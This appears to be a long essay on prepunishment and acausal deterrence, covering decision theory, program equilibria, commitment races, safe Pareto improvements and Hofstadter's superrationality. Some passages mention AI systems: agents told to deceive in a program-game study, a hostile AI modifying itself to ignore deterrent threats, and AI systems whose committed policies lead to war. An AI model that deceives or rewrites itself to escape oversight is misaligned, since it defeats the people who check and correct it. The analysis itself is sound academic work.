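Kaiserman (2023), in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, defends prepunishment in principle and thinks it can deter. One objection is that people who have already been punished for a crime may as well commit it. Kaiserman replies that postpunishment doesn't prevent the crime it punishes either, and that the aim in both cases is to prevent other crimes.

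Kaiserman gives more attention to a would-be murderer with a finger on the trigger, who reasons that any prepunishment would have come by now. He divides murderers by whether the authorities could convict them before the crime and whether they could afterwards. Each letter stands for the probability that the would-be murderer, if they kill, belongs to a particular group.

| | Can convict afterwards | Cannot convict afterwards |
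|---|---|---|
| Can convict beforehand | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
| Cannot convict beforehand | *p*₃ | *p*₄ |

Without prepunishment, the chance of punishment for a murder is *p*₁ + *p*₃. If the authorities prepunish only the people they could not convict later, the chance as judged well before the crime rises to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃. Someone who is about to pull the trigger and has not been punished can rule out being in the *p*₂ group, so their chance of punishment is (*p*₁ + *p*₃)/(*p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄), which is also higher than *p*₁ + *p*₃.

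For example, if the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, the chance of punishment is 30% without prepunishment. With prepunishment, it is 70% in advance and 50% at the trigger. In the invented game, offending is worth 0.5 at a 30% risk and −0.5 at a 50% risk, so prepunishing other people would stop this person at the last moment.

Kaiserman then undercuts this apparent reply to Greene. The authorities could get the same effect by writing to tell everyone in the *p*₂ group that they would escape punishment. People who received no letter would then raise their estimate just as much. Fear of postpunishment stops the person at the trigger, and the absence of a prepunishment only makes postpunishment seem more likely. At MegaTech, which has no postpunishment, the risk at the moment of choice would still be zero.

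Kaiserman therefore relies on earlier choices. If murder carries a 70% chance of punishment at some point instead of 30%, people have more reason to avoid conspiracies and bad company and to deal with resentments before they grow. Parents and teachers also have more reason to steer children away from crime. Greene recognizes such effects too, since they work through preferences and self-binding. His warning is mainly about a system that has abandoned postpunishment, whereas Kaiserman's authorities keep postpunishment and prepunish only people who would otherwise escape it. The example of John's gun also limits what Kaiserman can claim, because a good upbringing protects a child from prepunishment only if it has its effect before the authorities make their prediction.

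### Should someone who has already paid still refrain?

In the discussion of Hitler's wallet, one participant said that a person who has already suffered the penalty has nothing left to lose and may as well become a villain. Another thought that this person should still refrain, for their own benefit, just as a player in the transparent Newcomb problem should take one box even after seeing that the predictor left it empty. If a player would do that, a predictor that leaves the box empty has made a mistake.

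The reply to this was close to Lewis's view of threats. Before the prediction, it is rational to want to be a person who would take only the empty box. But anyone who is looking at an empty box has failed to become that person and should now take both. Similarly, someone who has already been punished should go ahead with the crime, while admitting that they must have been less than perfectly rational earlier.

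The participants also noticed that the problem does not specify how the predictor treats someone who will refrain if spared and offend if punished. The predictor will be right whether it punishes or spares this person, so the value of refraining after punishment depends on its rule for such people. The table applies the invented payoffs to three rules suggested in the discussion, assuming a perfect predictor and a penalty that leaves the offence possible.

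| Offender's policy | Punish unless they would refrain in either case | Toss a coin if their act depends on being punished | Punish only if they would offend in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refrain only if spared | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Always offend | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Being willing to refrain after punishment is worth 3 under the strictest rule and nothing under the most lenient. If the predictor can make mistakes, that willingness also has a disadvantage, because the predictor will sometimes punish a person who always refrains, and that person also forgoes the gain of 2.

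A punisher that only wants to prevent offences has a reason to prefer the lenient rule. Under that rule, it spares people who would refrain if spared, and they refrain. Under the strict rule, it punishes them and they offend, unless the rule has led them to adopt a more stubborn policy.

The remaining possibility is a person who offends if spared and refrains if punished. Williams allows that punishing someone for a crime they will almost certainly commit may still deter them. A perfect predictor could not be right about such a person, because they would do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

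### Must the offender know what the punishment is for?

Several participants thought stealing Hitler's wallet would be pointless, because he would never connect the theft with crimes he had not yet committed. Others thought a correlation between crime and misfortune would be enough to reduce crime. If future criminals regularly suffered misfortunes, people might come to sense that criminals fare badly, and evolution could weaken criminal tendencies, even if nobody understood why.

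The objection to this was that people would find a more likely explanation. Someone whose wallet disappears will suspect a thief rather than a time traveller, and someone who hears that criminals had unlucky childhoods will conclude that hardship leads to crime. A single theft would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary bad luck. One participant thought the calculation might change if many people were in the punisher's position.

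Learning from a pattern of misfortunes is causal deterrence, since potential offenders must observe a long series of punishments. Agents who never meet can't observe one. They can be deterred only if they work out, before they act, which act the punisher objects to and that it punishes people it expects to commit that act. This doesn't depend on whether the victim of a particular punishment understands it. One participant first insisted that the punished person must know the reason, but later reached a similar view. He decided that everyone subject to the rule needs to know it, and that the person punished has no special need to know, except that they may not have realized the act was an offence, or may retaliate if they think the harm was unprovoked.

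### Which offenders can such a punishment reach?

Causal decision theorists cannot be deterred if no signal can pass between them and the punisher. John could protect himself by not buying a gun because his choice came before the prediction and affected it. Nothing a potential offender does can affect a prediction made outside its light cone, so a causal decision theorist in that position has no reason even to commit itself in advance.

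If the punisher lives later and can find traces of the offence, an agent that follows causal decision theory can refrain for the ordinary reason that offending could cause the punishment, even though the agent has to predict the punisher's policy.

Evidential decision theorists are easier to deter when no signal can pass between them and the punisher than they are at MegaTech. They cannot see whether a distant punisher has already acted against something they care about, so offending would be evidence that it has. With the invented payoffs, that is enough to deter them if the punisher predicts correctly more than 70% of the time. Agents who choose by policy can be deterred even when they can see the penalty.

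These limits affect the punisher's calculation, since the threshold in the earlier model depended on *p*, the share of potential offenders who hold back because of the punisher's actual policy. When no signal passes in either direction, *p* can include only evidential and policy-based reasoners who have worked out that policy and think the punisher can predict them. If all potential offenders are causal theorists, *p* is zero and a policy of punishing them only adds to the punisher's losses.

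## What happens when punisher and offender each predict the other's policy?

Whether punishing is worthwhile depends on *p*, the share of potential offenders who respond to the policy, and the earlier examples assumed a value for it. But a potential offender that predicts well can choose whether to respond to the policy. It may see that punishing agents who offend regardless is pointless, and become one of them for that reason.

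### Hanson's test case

In a 2009 online discussion of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai told the economist Robin Hanson that the theory seemed to solve every case in which a single agent's later choices conflict with its earlier plans, but that games with several players were still an open problem. Hanson replied that the ordinary conflicts of this kind in game theory all involve several agents, so it seemed odd to claim success everywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky insisted that the updateless theory and his own timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its own reasoning, had already solved the ordinary cases.

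Hanson then proposed a test with the same structure as the invented game. One agent decides whether to cheat another. The victim wants to commit to punishing beforehand, but would rather not punish once it has been cheated.

Dai blamed the reversal on updating, meaning that the victim treats the cheating as a fixed fact. If both know that the offender can accurately predict the victim, the victim should reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that the offender expected punishment, and so less likely that the offender cheated. On this reasoning, the victim should punish.

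He then conceded that this did not fully solve the problem, because the other agent can reason the same way. It can decide to cheat no matter what it predicts the victim will do, expecting the victim to foresee this and realize that punishing is pointless. Updateless reasoning removes the conflict between earlier and later choices, but it turns a sequential game into one where the players choose policies simultaneously, which has more equilibria.

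Another participant pointed out that game theorists already treat sequential games this way when they look for Nash equilibria, and that only subgame perfection excludes "never cheat, always punish cheating". Dai accepted the correction and said his point was that backward induction no longer seems reasonable for updateless agents, and that it was unclear what else could narrow down the possible outcomes.

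The participant also mentioned that punishing only some of the time can support compliance. In the invented game, a potential offender has no reason to offend when the probability of punishment, *p*, is at least 0.4. The punisher can't gain by changing *p* either, because it gets 0 from someone who doesn't offend. Not offending is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every *p* from 0.4 to 1. Offending is an equilibrium only when *p* is 0, because the punisher gets −4 − *p* from an offence and so does best by never punishing.

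A few offenders who can't be deterred are enough to eliminate the compliant equilibria. Suppose that one potential offender in ten offends whatever the policy is, while the other nine hold back. If the punisher takes everyone's behaviour as given, its average payoff is −0.1(4 + *p*), so it does best never to punish. It has a reason to keep punishing only if the other nine would notice a change in its policy and respond. In that case, it gets −0.5 by always punishing, about −0.44 by punishing slightly more than 40% of offences, and −4 by never punishing. A Nash equilibrium in simultaneous choices leaves out this response.

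### An offence that was not supposed to happen

Yudkowsky worried about what a punisher should think if an agent it believed it had deterred offends anyway. Under timeless decision theory, the punisher learns from the offence that it was wrong to expect the threat to work, and it may then have no motive to punish. An updateless punisher ignores this evidence and punishes. But Yudkowsky became unsure whether even this agent would cope. It might conclude that the offence was logically impossible because the offender's choice depended on the punisher's, and it was unclear what it should do then.

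One participant answered that if there was always some chance of an offence despite the policy, the punisher should expect to punish occasionally. Yudkowsky called this the convenient version of the problem and asked about a case where the offence means the punisher was mistaken about which algorithm the offender runs. The reply was that a decision algorithm should never be mistaken, only uncertain.

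That reply works for the earlier model whenever the punisher assigns some probability to meeting an offender it cannot deter. If the punisher is certain that everyone will heed its policy, it gives an offence probability zero, so its expected payoff is the same whatever it plans to do in response. But the plan still matters to anyone predicting it. If the punisher would drop its policy once an offence proved its belief wrong, any potential offender could escape punishment just by offending.

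Yudkowsky also suggested that the punisher may have to recognize itself as a copy inside the offender's reasoning about what would happen. This is easiest to picture if the offender predicts by simulating the punisher's response to an offence. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that cannot tell whether they are real or simulated and that care only about what happens in reality. Suppose the punisher in the invented game is such an agent, and let *s* be the probability that the offence it faces is simulated. If the offence is simulated, punishing deters the real offender and saves 4. If it is real, the punisher loses 1 by punishing. Punishing is therefore better when 4*s* > 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 0.2. This is also the share of heedful offenders that made the policy worthwhile in the earlier model. Even a causal decision theorist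 could punish for this reason, provided that it is unsure whether it is in a simulation.

### How can two predictors avoid an endless regress?

If each agent predicts the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision. Game theorists have studied ways to avoid this regress in *program games*, where players submit computer programs that read each other's source code and then act for them. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had studied the setting earlier.

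The programs also avoid a standard objection to threats, that the threatener may be bluffing, because their code will actually run. A man who taps a baseball bat and talks about people he has beaten up proves little, because if such displays worked, people with no intention of hitting anyone would use them too.

The simplest program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. It doesn't need to predict the other program, so it avoids the regress. But an extra space in one copy makes both defect, and agents who cannot communicate would have little hope of agreeing on the exact text.

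Other programs look for a proof about what their opponent will do. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Given enough time to search, two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, and the proof system can itself prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" also proves the statement. So there is a proof that both cooperate, and both programs find it.

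The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when its search for a proof fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, pair this program with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. They show that the first defects and the second cooperates, however long they search. They also describe pairs whose outcome remains unknown because one program would have to prove that the other's search fails, and that proof may be longer than its own search allows.

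Proofs are hard to find for opponents as opaque as a large neural network. A simulating program only needs to run its opponent, and it can avoid the regress by stopping at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an earlier program by Oesterheld that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average.

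### The punishment game between two programs

The invented game becomes a program game if the offender's program outputs "refrain" or "offend" and the punisher's program outputs a policy for responding to an offence, either "punish" or "spare". The four programs below are also invented.

- **Heed** outputs "refrain" immediately with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it runs the punisher's program, and refrains if the result is "punish" and offends if it is "spare".
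- **Defy** always offends.
- **Firm** always punishes.
- **Yield** outputs "punish" immediately with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it runs the offender's program, and outputs "punish" if that program refrains and "spare" if it offends.

Here is one possible run of Heed against Yield:

1. Heed does not stop immediately, so it runs a copy of Yield.
2. The copy of Yield does not stop either, and runs a second copy of Heed.
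3. The second Heed happens to stop, and outputs "refrain".
4. The copy of Yield therefore outputs "punish".
5. The original Heed receives "punish" and refrains.

The original Yield runs its own chain and arrives at "punish". Longer chains give the same results, because both programs stop on answers that fit compliance. If Heed stopped on "offend" and Yield on "spare", every encounter would end in an unpunished offence. If Heed stopped on "offend" but Yield still stopped on "punish", the result of each chain would depend on which program happened to stop, so Heed would offend about half the time, Yield would punish about half the time, and about a quarter of encounters would end in a punished offence. Simulation ends the regress, but the equilibrium depends on the answers the programs stop on.

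The table gives the average payoffs, with the offender's first.

| | Firm | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Heed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Defy | −3, −5 | 1.95, −4.01 |

Heed and Firm form a program equilibrium. An offender that switched to Defy would get −3, and if the punisher switched to always sparing, Heed would offend in 99% of encounters. Heed and Yield also produce compliance, but they are not an equilibrium because the offender could gain 1.95 by switching to Defy. Defy and a program that always spares form another equilibrium, which corresponds to Dai's stubborn cheat facing a victim that gives up.

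These payoffs are almost the same as in the original game, with "defy or heed" in place of "offend or refrain" and "firm or yielding" in place of "punish or not". Even though the agents can read each other's code, Dai's problem remains, now in the choice of which program to run. The problem of hopeless cases also returns. If a tenth of potential offenders run Defy and the rest run Heed, Firm averages −0.5 and Yield about −0.4, because Yield doesn't waste punishments on the defiant. Firm is better only if potential offenders foresee a yielding punisher and become defiant in response.

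### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, named after similar results for repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of independently chosen strategies produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can.

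In the invented game, a punisher that always punishes can limit the offender to 0, which the offender gets by refraining. An offender that always offends can limit the punisher to −4. The theorem therefore allows full compliance, where both get 0, and unpunished offending, where the offender gets 2 and the punisher gets −4. It also allows compromises, such as offending half the time without punishment, which gives the offender 1 and the punisher −2. To enforce this compromise, each program plays its part only if the other player uses the agreed program. Otherwise, the punisher always punishes and the offender always offends. The theorem also allows wasteful outcomes, as long as neither player gets less than their minimax payoff.

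Simulation cannot always achieve this full range. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate, everyone gets 6. A lone defector gets 11 if nobody responds and 8 if player 1 takes 3 from it. Its payoff falls to 5 only if the other potential cooperator also stops cooperating, so deterring defection requires both other players to punish.

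A simulation may then show player 2 defecting only to punish player 3, and player 1 needs to know which of them defected first. Player 1 could find out by simulating both, but each simulation would then start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. With this shared sequence, simulating programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that are strictly better than minimax. Without it, they can still cooperate in this example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that they cannot achieve every outcome the folk theorem allows. Isolated agents could not set up such a sequence by talking to each other.

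Kovarik and colleagues study a setting in which both agents watch a simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents watch another simulation, and so on, until a request for a further simulation is randomly refused. They prove that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The agents can cooperate by using a *grim trigger* policy, which defects forever after seeing a defection, because each agent is probably in a simulation that the next pair will watch. But one agent can use the same threat to extort the other, demanding that it accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

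### What if each can read only part of the other's policy?

Agents who never meet have to work from rough models of each other rather than source code. Duclaux and colleagues study this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other might be. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the pure equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of the original game, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears.

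In the invented game, the theorem doesn't rule out "no offence, punish any offence", because that was already a Nash equilibrium. But if one in ten potential offenders can't be deterred, a punisher that takes everyone else's behaviour as given saves money by not punishing. If it can do this undetected, the only remaining equilibrium is that everyone offends and no one punishes.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma at different levels of transparency. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that its information removes. The programs cooperated only if they were confident enough that their opponent was worth cooperating with. When they required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. When they required 50%, a transparency of 0.14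 was enough if the information was about the opponent's behaviour, and 0.07 if it was about the text of its code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and may not carry over to punishment, but the results suggest that more cautious agents need to know much more about each other to cooperate.

Language models can already predict some policies well from their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. The test covered only how programs treat a cooperative opponent,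 but deterrence depends on how they would treat an offender.

### Which equilibrium do the players reach?

Choosing between equilibria is easy when everyone prefers the same one. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites one player's code after reading the other's. The model quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players receive the same payoff, but its results in a more complicated food-gathering game were unstable.

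The Prisoner's Dilemma involves some conflict, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues found fully cooperative, partly cooperative and fully uncooperative equilibria among their eight programs under full transparency. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation.

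Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got more mixed results when the language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs and could read its opponent's previous program between rounds. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximize their payoff took over. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied mainly on the history of play, which isolated agents would not have.

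In the punishment game, the punisher and the offender prefer different equilibria. Under the same model of spreading programs, with the invented payoffs, the outcome depends on the starting shares of defiant offenders and firm punishers. If half of offenders are defiant and 90% of punishers are firm, defiance dies out while about 87% of punishers are still firm. If only half of punishers start out firm, defiance takes over and firmness disappears. Being firm never gives a punisher a higher payoff than yielding in any encounter, so firmness survives only if defiance disappears first.

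### Committing first without a clock

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents that choose their own policies can be drawn into a race to commit first. In his account, agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, and not about how their options came about, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. They will also give in to credible threats themselves unless reputation matters enough. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

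An agent can be "first" without being earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other as it reasons, and adapts its choices to the commitments it has learned about so far. In the program game, Firm is first relative to Heed because Heed's output depends on Firm's, but not the other way around. A punisher who lives a thousand years after the offender can be first in this sense. Predicting well can even be a disadvantage, because an agent that discovers the other's commitment before making its own may find that giving way is now its best option.

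This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. He expects the pressure to commit early to be worst in acausal bargaining, where others base their decisions on an agent's thoughts and bluffing is impossible. If both sides commit without knowing the other's commitment, they can lock in the outcome both like least. In the invented game, that outcome is Defy against Firm, with payoffs of −3 and −5.

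One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little earlier, so they may commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves and worry about their reputations, while an AI system could bind itself by changing its code. He calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and is unsure how big the problem is. His argument also applies mainly to agents that give in to commitments they discover, because committing first brings no advantage if nobody gives in.

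### Can a potential offender simply ignore threats?

Kokotajlo notes that the target of a threat can protect itself by credibly committing first not to give in. A threatener that foresees this can expect to gain nothing from the threat and to lose something by carrying it out. Critics of Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI similarly replied that the AI could modify itself to ignore the threat.

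Such a policy seems sensible against extortion, but it can also stop justified punishment from deterring offenders. A natural test for a threat is whether the agent would carry out the harm even if doing so could not influence anyone. Firm fails this test because punishing lowers its payoff by 1 and brings it nothing besides influence. A potential offender that ignores every threat that fails the test therefore behaves like Defy. It could make an exception for punishments of real offences, but only if it and the punisher agree on what counts as an offence.

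Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that have each committed to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* as its limit, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the systems meet years later, their commitments lead to war.

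An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. Ann and Ben can agree on any deal that gives Ann *x* and Ben 20 − 2*x*, with *x* between 5 and 10, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives Ann 5 and Ben 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If Ben is committed to the first and Ann to the second, each sees the other as a bully, and no deal satisfies both.

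Defying a threat can also be a reasonable gamble that goes wrong. In the invented game, a potential offender that thinks there is a 30% chance that the punisher is firm expects to gain 0.5 by offending. Suppose the punisher thinks half of potential offenders would heed a firm policy and defy a softer one. As in the earlier model, it then expects −2.5 from being firm and −4 from being softer, so it chooses to be firm. If both act on their estimates, the offender ends up with −3 and the punisher with −5.

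### Limiting the damage when commitments clash

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to both sides' policies that leave neither side worse off, whatever the original policies would have done. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have.

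*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. In its example, two people must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, the third is worth 1 to each, and missing the meeting is worth nothing. Each person expects that a program that always insists on their favourite slot will make the other's program give way, so both submit such programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

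They could have added a renegotiation step. A renegotiating program first computes the outcome of both sides' original programs. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs select the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original program. Here, both could select the third slot and get 1 each without giving up their original demands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is at least as well off in expectation if they are willing to renegotiate. One assumption is that nobody will punish this willingness. Players also have no reason to refuse an improvement that gives each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each, and the result does not guarantee more.

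The efficient outcomes in the invented game range from compliance to unpunished offending, so the guaranteed payoffs would be 0 for the offender and −4 for the punisher. Both are better than the −3 and −5 of a clash. But a potential offender that foresees this agreement no longer has reason to fear a firm punisher. Defying one gets it 0, the same as refraining, and it might do better by meeting a punisher that gives way. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given, so it leaves out this loss of deterrence.

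To keep its deterrent, the punisher has to leave a defiant offender with an average payoff below 0. Punishing 60% of offences would give a defiant offender −1 on average and the punisher −4.6, so both would lose less in a clash than under certain punishment. The punisher could adopt this policy without any agreement, since any probability of punishment above 40% deters in this game. The probability would need to be further above 40% if potential offenders could estimate it only roughly.

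## When punishers are many and separate, does one decision stand for all?

A potential offender that might face any of a hundred punishers cares how many of them would punish. Each punisher controls only its own policy. If the punishers can't communicate, they can't agree on a joint policy or check what the others are doing.

In *When should you punish someone for a crime they will commit*, the LessWrong thread that discusses Hitler's wallet, one participant thought that punishing future criminals would deter people only if there were many stories of it happening. On this view, someone who will be the only person ever able to punish this way has no reason to do it, because the stories will never accumulate. But if many people will be in the same position, and each may or may not punish, it may make sense to choose as if deciding for all of them. The participant thought the right answer could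 be anywhere between "never" and "always", depending partly on how often others would punish given that you do.

Another participant used timeless decision theory to argue that anyone who punishes acausally increases the number of others who do. Someone replied that such links between different people's behaviour are negligible. They disagreed about how strong the links are, but a punisher can have a reason to act even if their decision is linked to those of only some of the others.

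### Twenty friends and one dilemma

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) gives the best-known defence of the idea of choosing for everyone in one's position. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose a single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma without consulting anyone. He then matched each choice against the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players got $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 in total if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

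Hofstadter thought his friends should cooperate. He argued that a valid argument about what to do must convince every rational player, just as two schoolchildren far apart who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Rational players in the same situation will therefore all make the same choice, so each only needs to compare the $57 they would get if everyone cooperated with the $19 they would get if everyone defected. He called players *superrational* if they reason like this, count on the others to do so, and count on the others to count on everyone else.

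Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each, and some had cooperated for reasons Hofstadter considered wrong. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to name him as a defector.

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define the idea formally. A choice is superrational if every player does at least as well when everyone makes it as when everyone makes any other single choice. They prove that such a choice always exists in symmetric games, where the players have the same options and swapping the players only swaps their payoffs. Other games may have none. Superrationality therefore can't determine whether a potential offender or a punisher should give way, because they don't have the same options. It can apply among the punishers, but the group has no superrational choice if even one punisher would lose more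 by following the policy than it would gain from everyone's punishing.

Superrational players may also choose at random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, which one of them wins by being the only one to send a telegram. If they all send one or all refrain, nobody wins. They do best if each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Punishers would be in a similar position if deterrence needed only one of them.

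### How many others go with one punisher?

Hofstadter also posed a less demanding question, which was to what extent a player's own choice tells it about the choices of the others. The answer doesn't have to be "completely" or "not at all". For punishers, it can be expressed as an *effective number of punishers*, *k*, which is oneself plus the expected number of others whose choice to punish goes with one's own. For a punisher called A,

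*k* = 1 + Σ (*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other punishers, *q*ᵢ is the probability that punisher *i* punishes given that A does, and *r*ᵢ is the probability that it punishes given that A does not. In other words, *k* is how many more punishers A should expect if it punishes than if it doesn't.

If A's choice is no evidence of what the others will do, *k* is 1. If the others are certain to do whatever A does, as superrationality assumes, *k* is the size of the whole group. If there are 100 others and each is five percentage points more likely to punish when A does, *k* is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. Some of these differences in probability may be negative, for example if other punishers tend to predict that A will punish and leave the work to it.

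An agent's choice can be correlated with the choices of others like it simply because it doesn't know how likely such agents are to punish. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that 70% of agents like itself would punish and that only 30% would. If A decides to punish, the probability of the higher figure rises to 70%, and any other agent like A is 58% likely to punish. If A decides not to, that likelihood is 42%. The difference is 0.16, so with 100 others *k* is 17, counting A itself, even though A's choice has no effect on theirs.

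### Whose benefits and costs does the punisher count?

The next model and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each additional punisher prevents the same amount of harm, worth *b* in total, no matter how many punishers there already are. This is the case of *constant returns* to the number of punishers. Each punisher also pays a cost *c* whether or not anyone offends, as it would if it had to maintain a weapon or keep a guard. (In the earlier model, *c* was a cost that the punisher paid only after an offence.)

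An *impartial* punisher counts all benefits and costs equally, whoever receives them. If it considers only its own policy, punishing is worth *b* − *c*. If its decision is correlated with others', it expects choosing to punish to add *k* punishers, each contributing *b* − *c*, so punishing is worth *k*(*b* − *c*). The two values have the same sign whenever *k* is positive, so an impartial punisher can decide whether to punish without knowing how similarly others think. It would need to know this only if it were choosing between punishing and another project that more or fewer of them would join.

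A *self-interested* punisher counts only its own share, β, of the benefit from each additional punisher, and only its own loss, *c*, from punishing. It expects to gain *k*β and lose *c*, so it should punish if *k*β is greater than *c*. Whether it should punish can therefore depend entirely on *k*.

Suppose there are 101 punishers who share the benefits equally, with β = 0.1 and *c* = 1, so that *b* is 10.1. The table gives the value of punishing compared with not punishing.

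| Effective number of punishers | Impartial punisher | Self-interested punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 54.6 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 455 | 4 |

The self-interested punishers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 101 players. If they all punish, each is 9.1 better off than if none do, but a punisher that drops out while the rest continue gets 10. A self-interested punisher needs a *k* above 10 to gain from punishing, so a *k* of six is too low. With 100 others, a *k* above 10 means that each of them must be, on average, more than nine percentage points more likely to punish if it punishes than if it doesn't. The ignorant agent, with a *k* of 17, would gain 0.7 by punishing.

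A little concern for others can replace a good deal of correlation. A punisher that weights other punishers' gains and losses at 10% of its own would gain 0.1 by punishing, even with a *k* of 1. Weak concern and weak correlation also reinforce each other. Punishing is worth −0.8 with a weight of 1% and a *k* of 1, and −0.4 with a weight of zero and a *k* of 6. With a weight of 1% and a *k* of 6, it is worth 0.15, because the punisher also gives some weight to how the extra punishment it expects affects the others.

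### The causal theorist's objection

Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the dilemma because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. He defected because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", so he might as well treat everyone else's choice as fixed, and then defecting earns more. A causal decision theorist reasons the same way about punishers who never interact. On this view, *k* is always 1 for the purpose of deciding, because A's decision causes nobody else to punish. Correlation helps A estimate how many others will punish, but A gets its share of what their punishing achieves whether or not it joins them.

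Hofstadter replied with an example in which people seal their answers to the division problem in envelopes. One person is about to seal an answer of 49, checks it and changes it to 39. The other answers don't change, but this person now expects them to be 39 too. Similarly, a player whose reasoning leads to cooperation should expect that the others chose to cooperate, even if they sealed their choices a week ago, and this requires no telepathy or backward causation.

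The causal theorist can accept the whole story about the envelopes. If reasoning leads every player to the same answer, that answer might be to defect, and then everyone will correctly defect and collect $19. Hofstadter's argument also requires each player to choose between a world where all cooperate and one where all defect, but a player who controls one choice out of twenty doesn't have those options. Hofstadter admitted that "take your pick" was a misleading way to put it, since the players are working out an answer rather than picking one.

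An evidential theorist takes that further step openly, because "fifty more punishers than otherwise" is good news however it comes about. Judging policies in advance doesn't settle whether to take it, because updateless agents disagree about it too, as they do about the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma. So a self-interested punisher can be fully updateless and willing to carry out every punishment its policy requires, but still conclude that it should leave the punishing to others.

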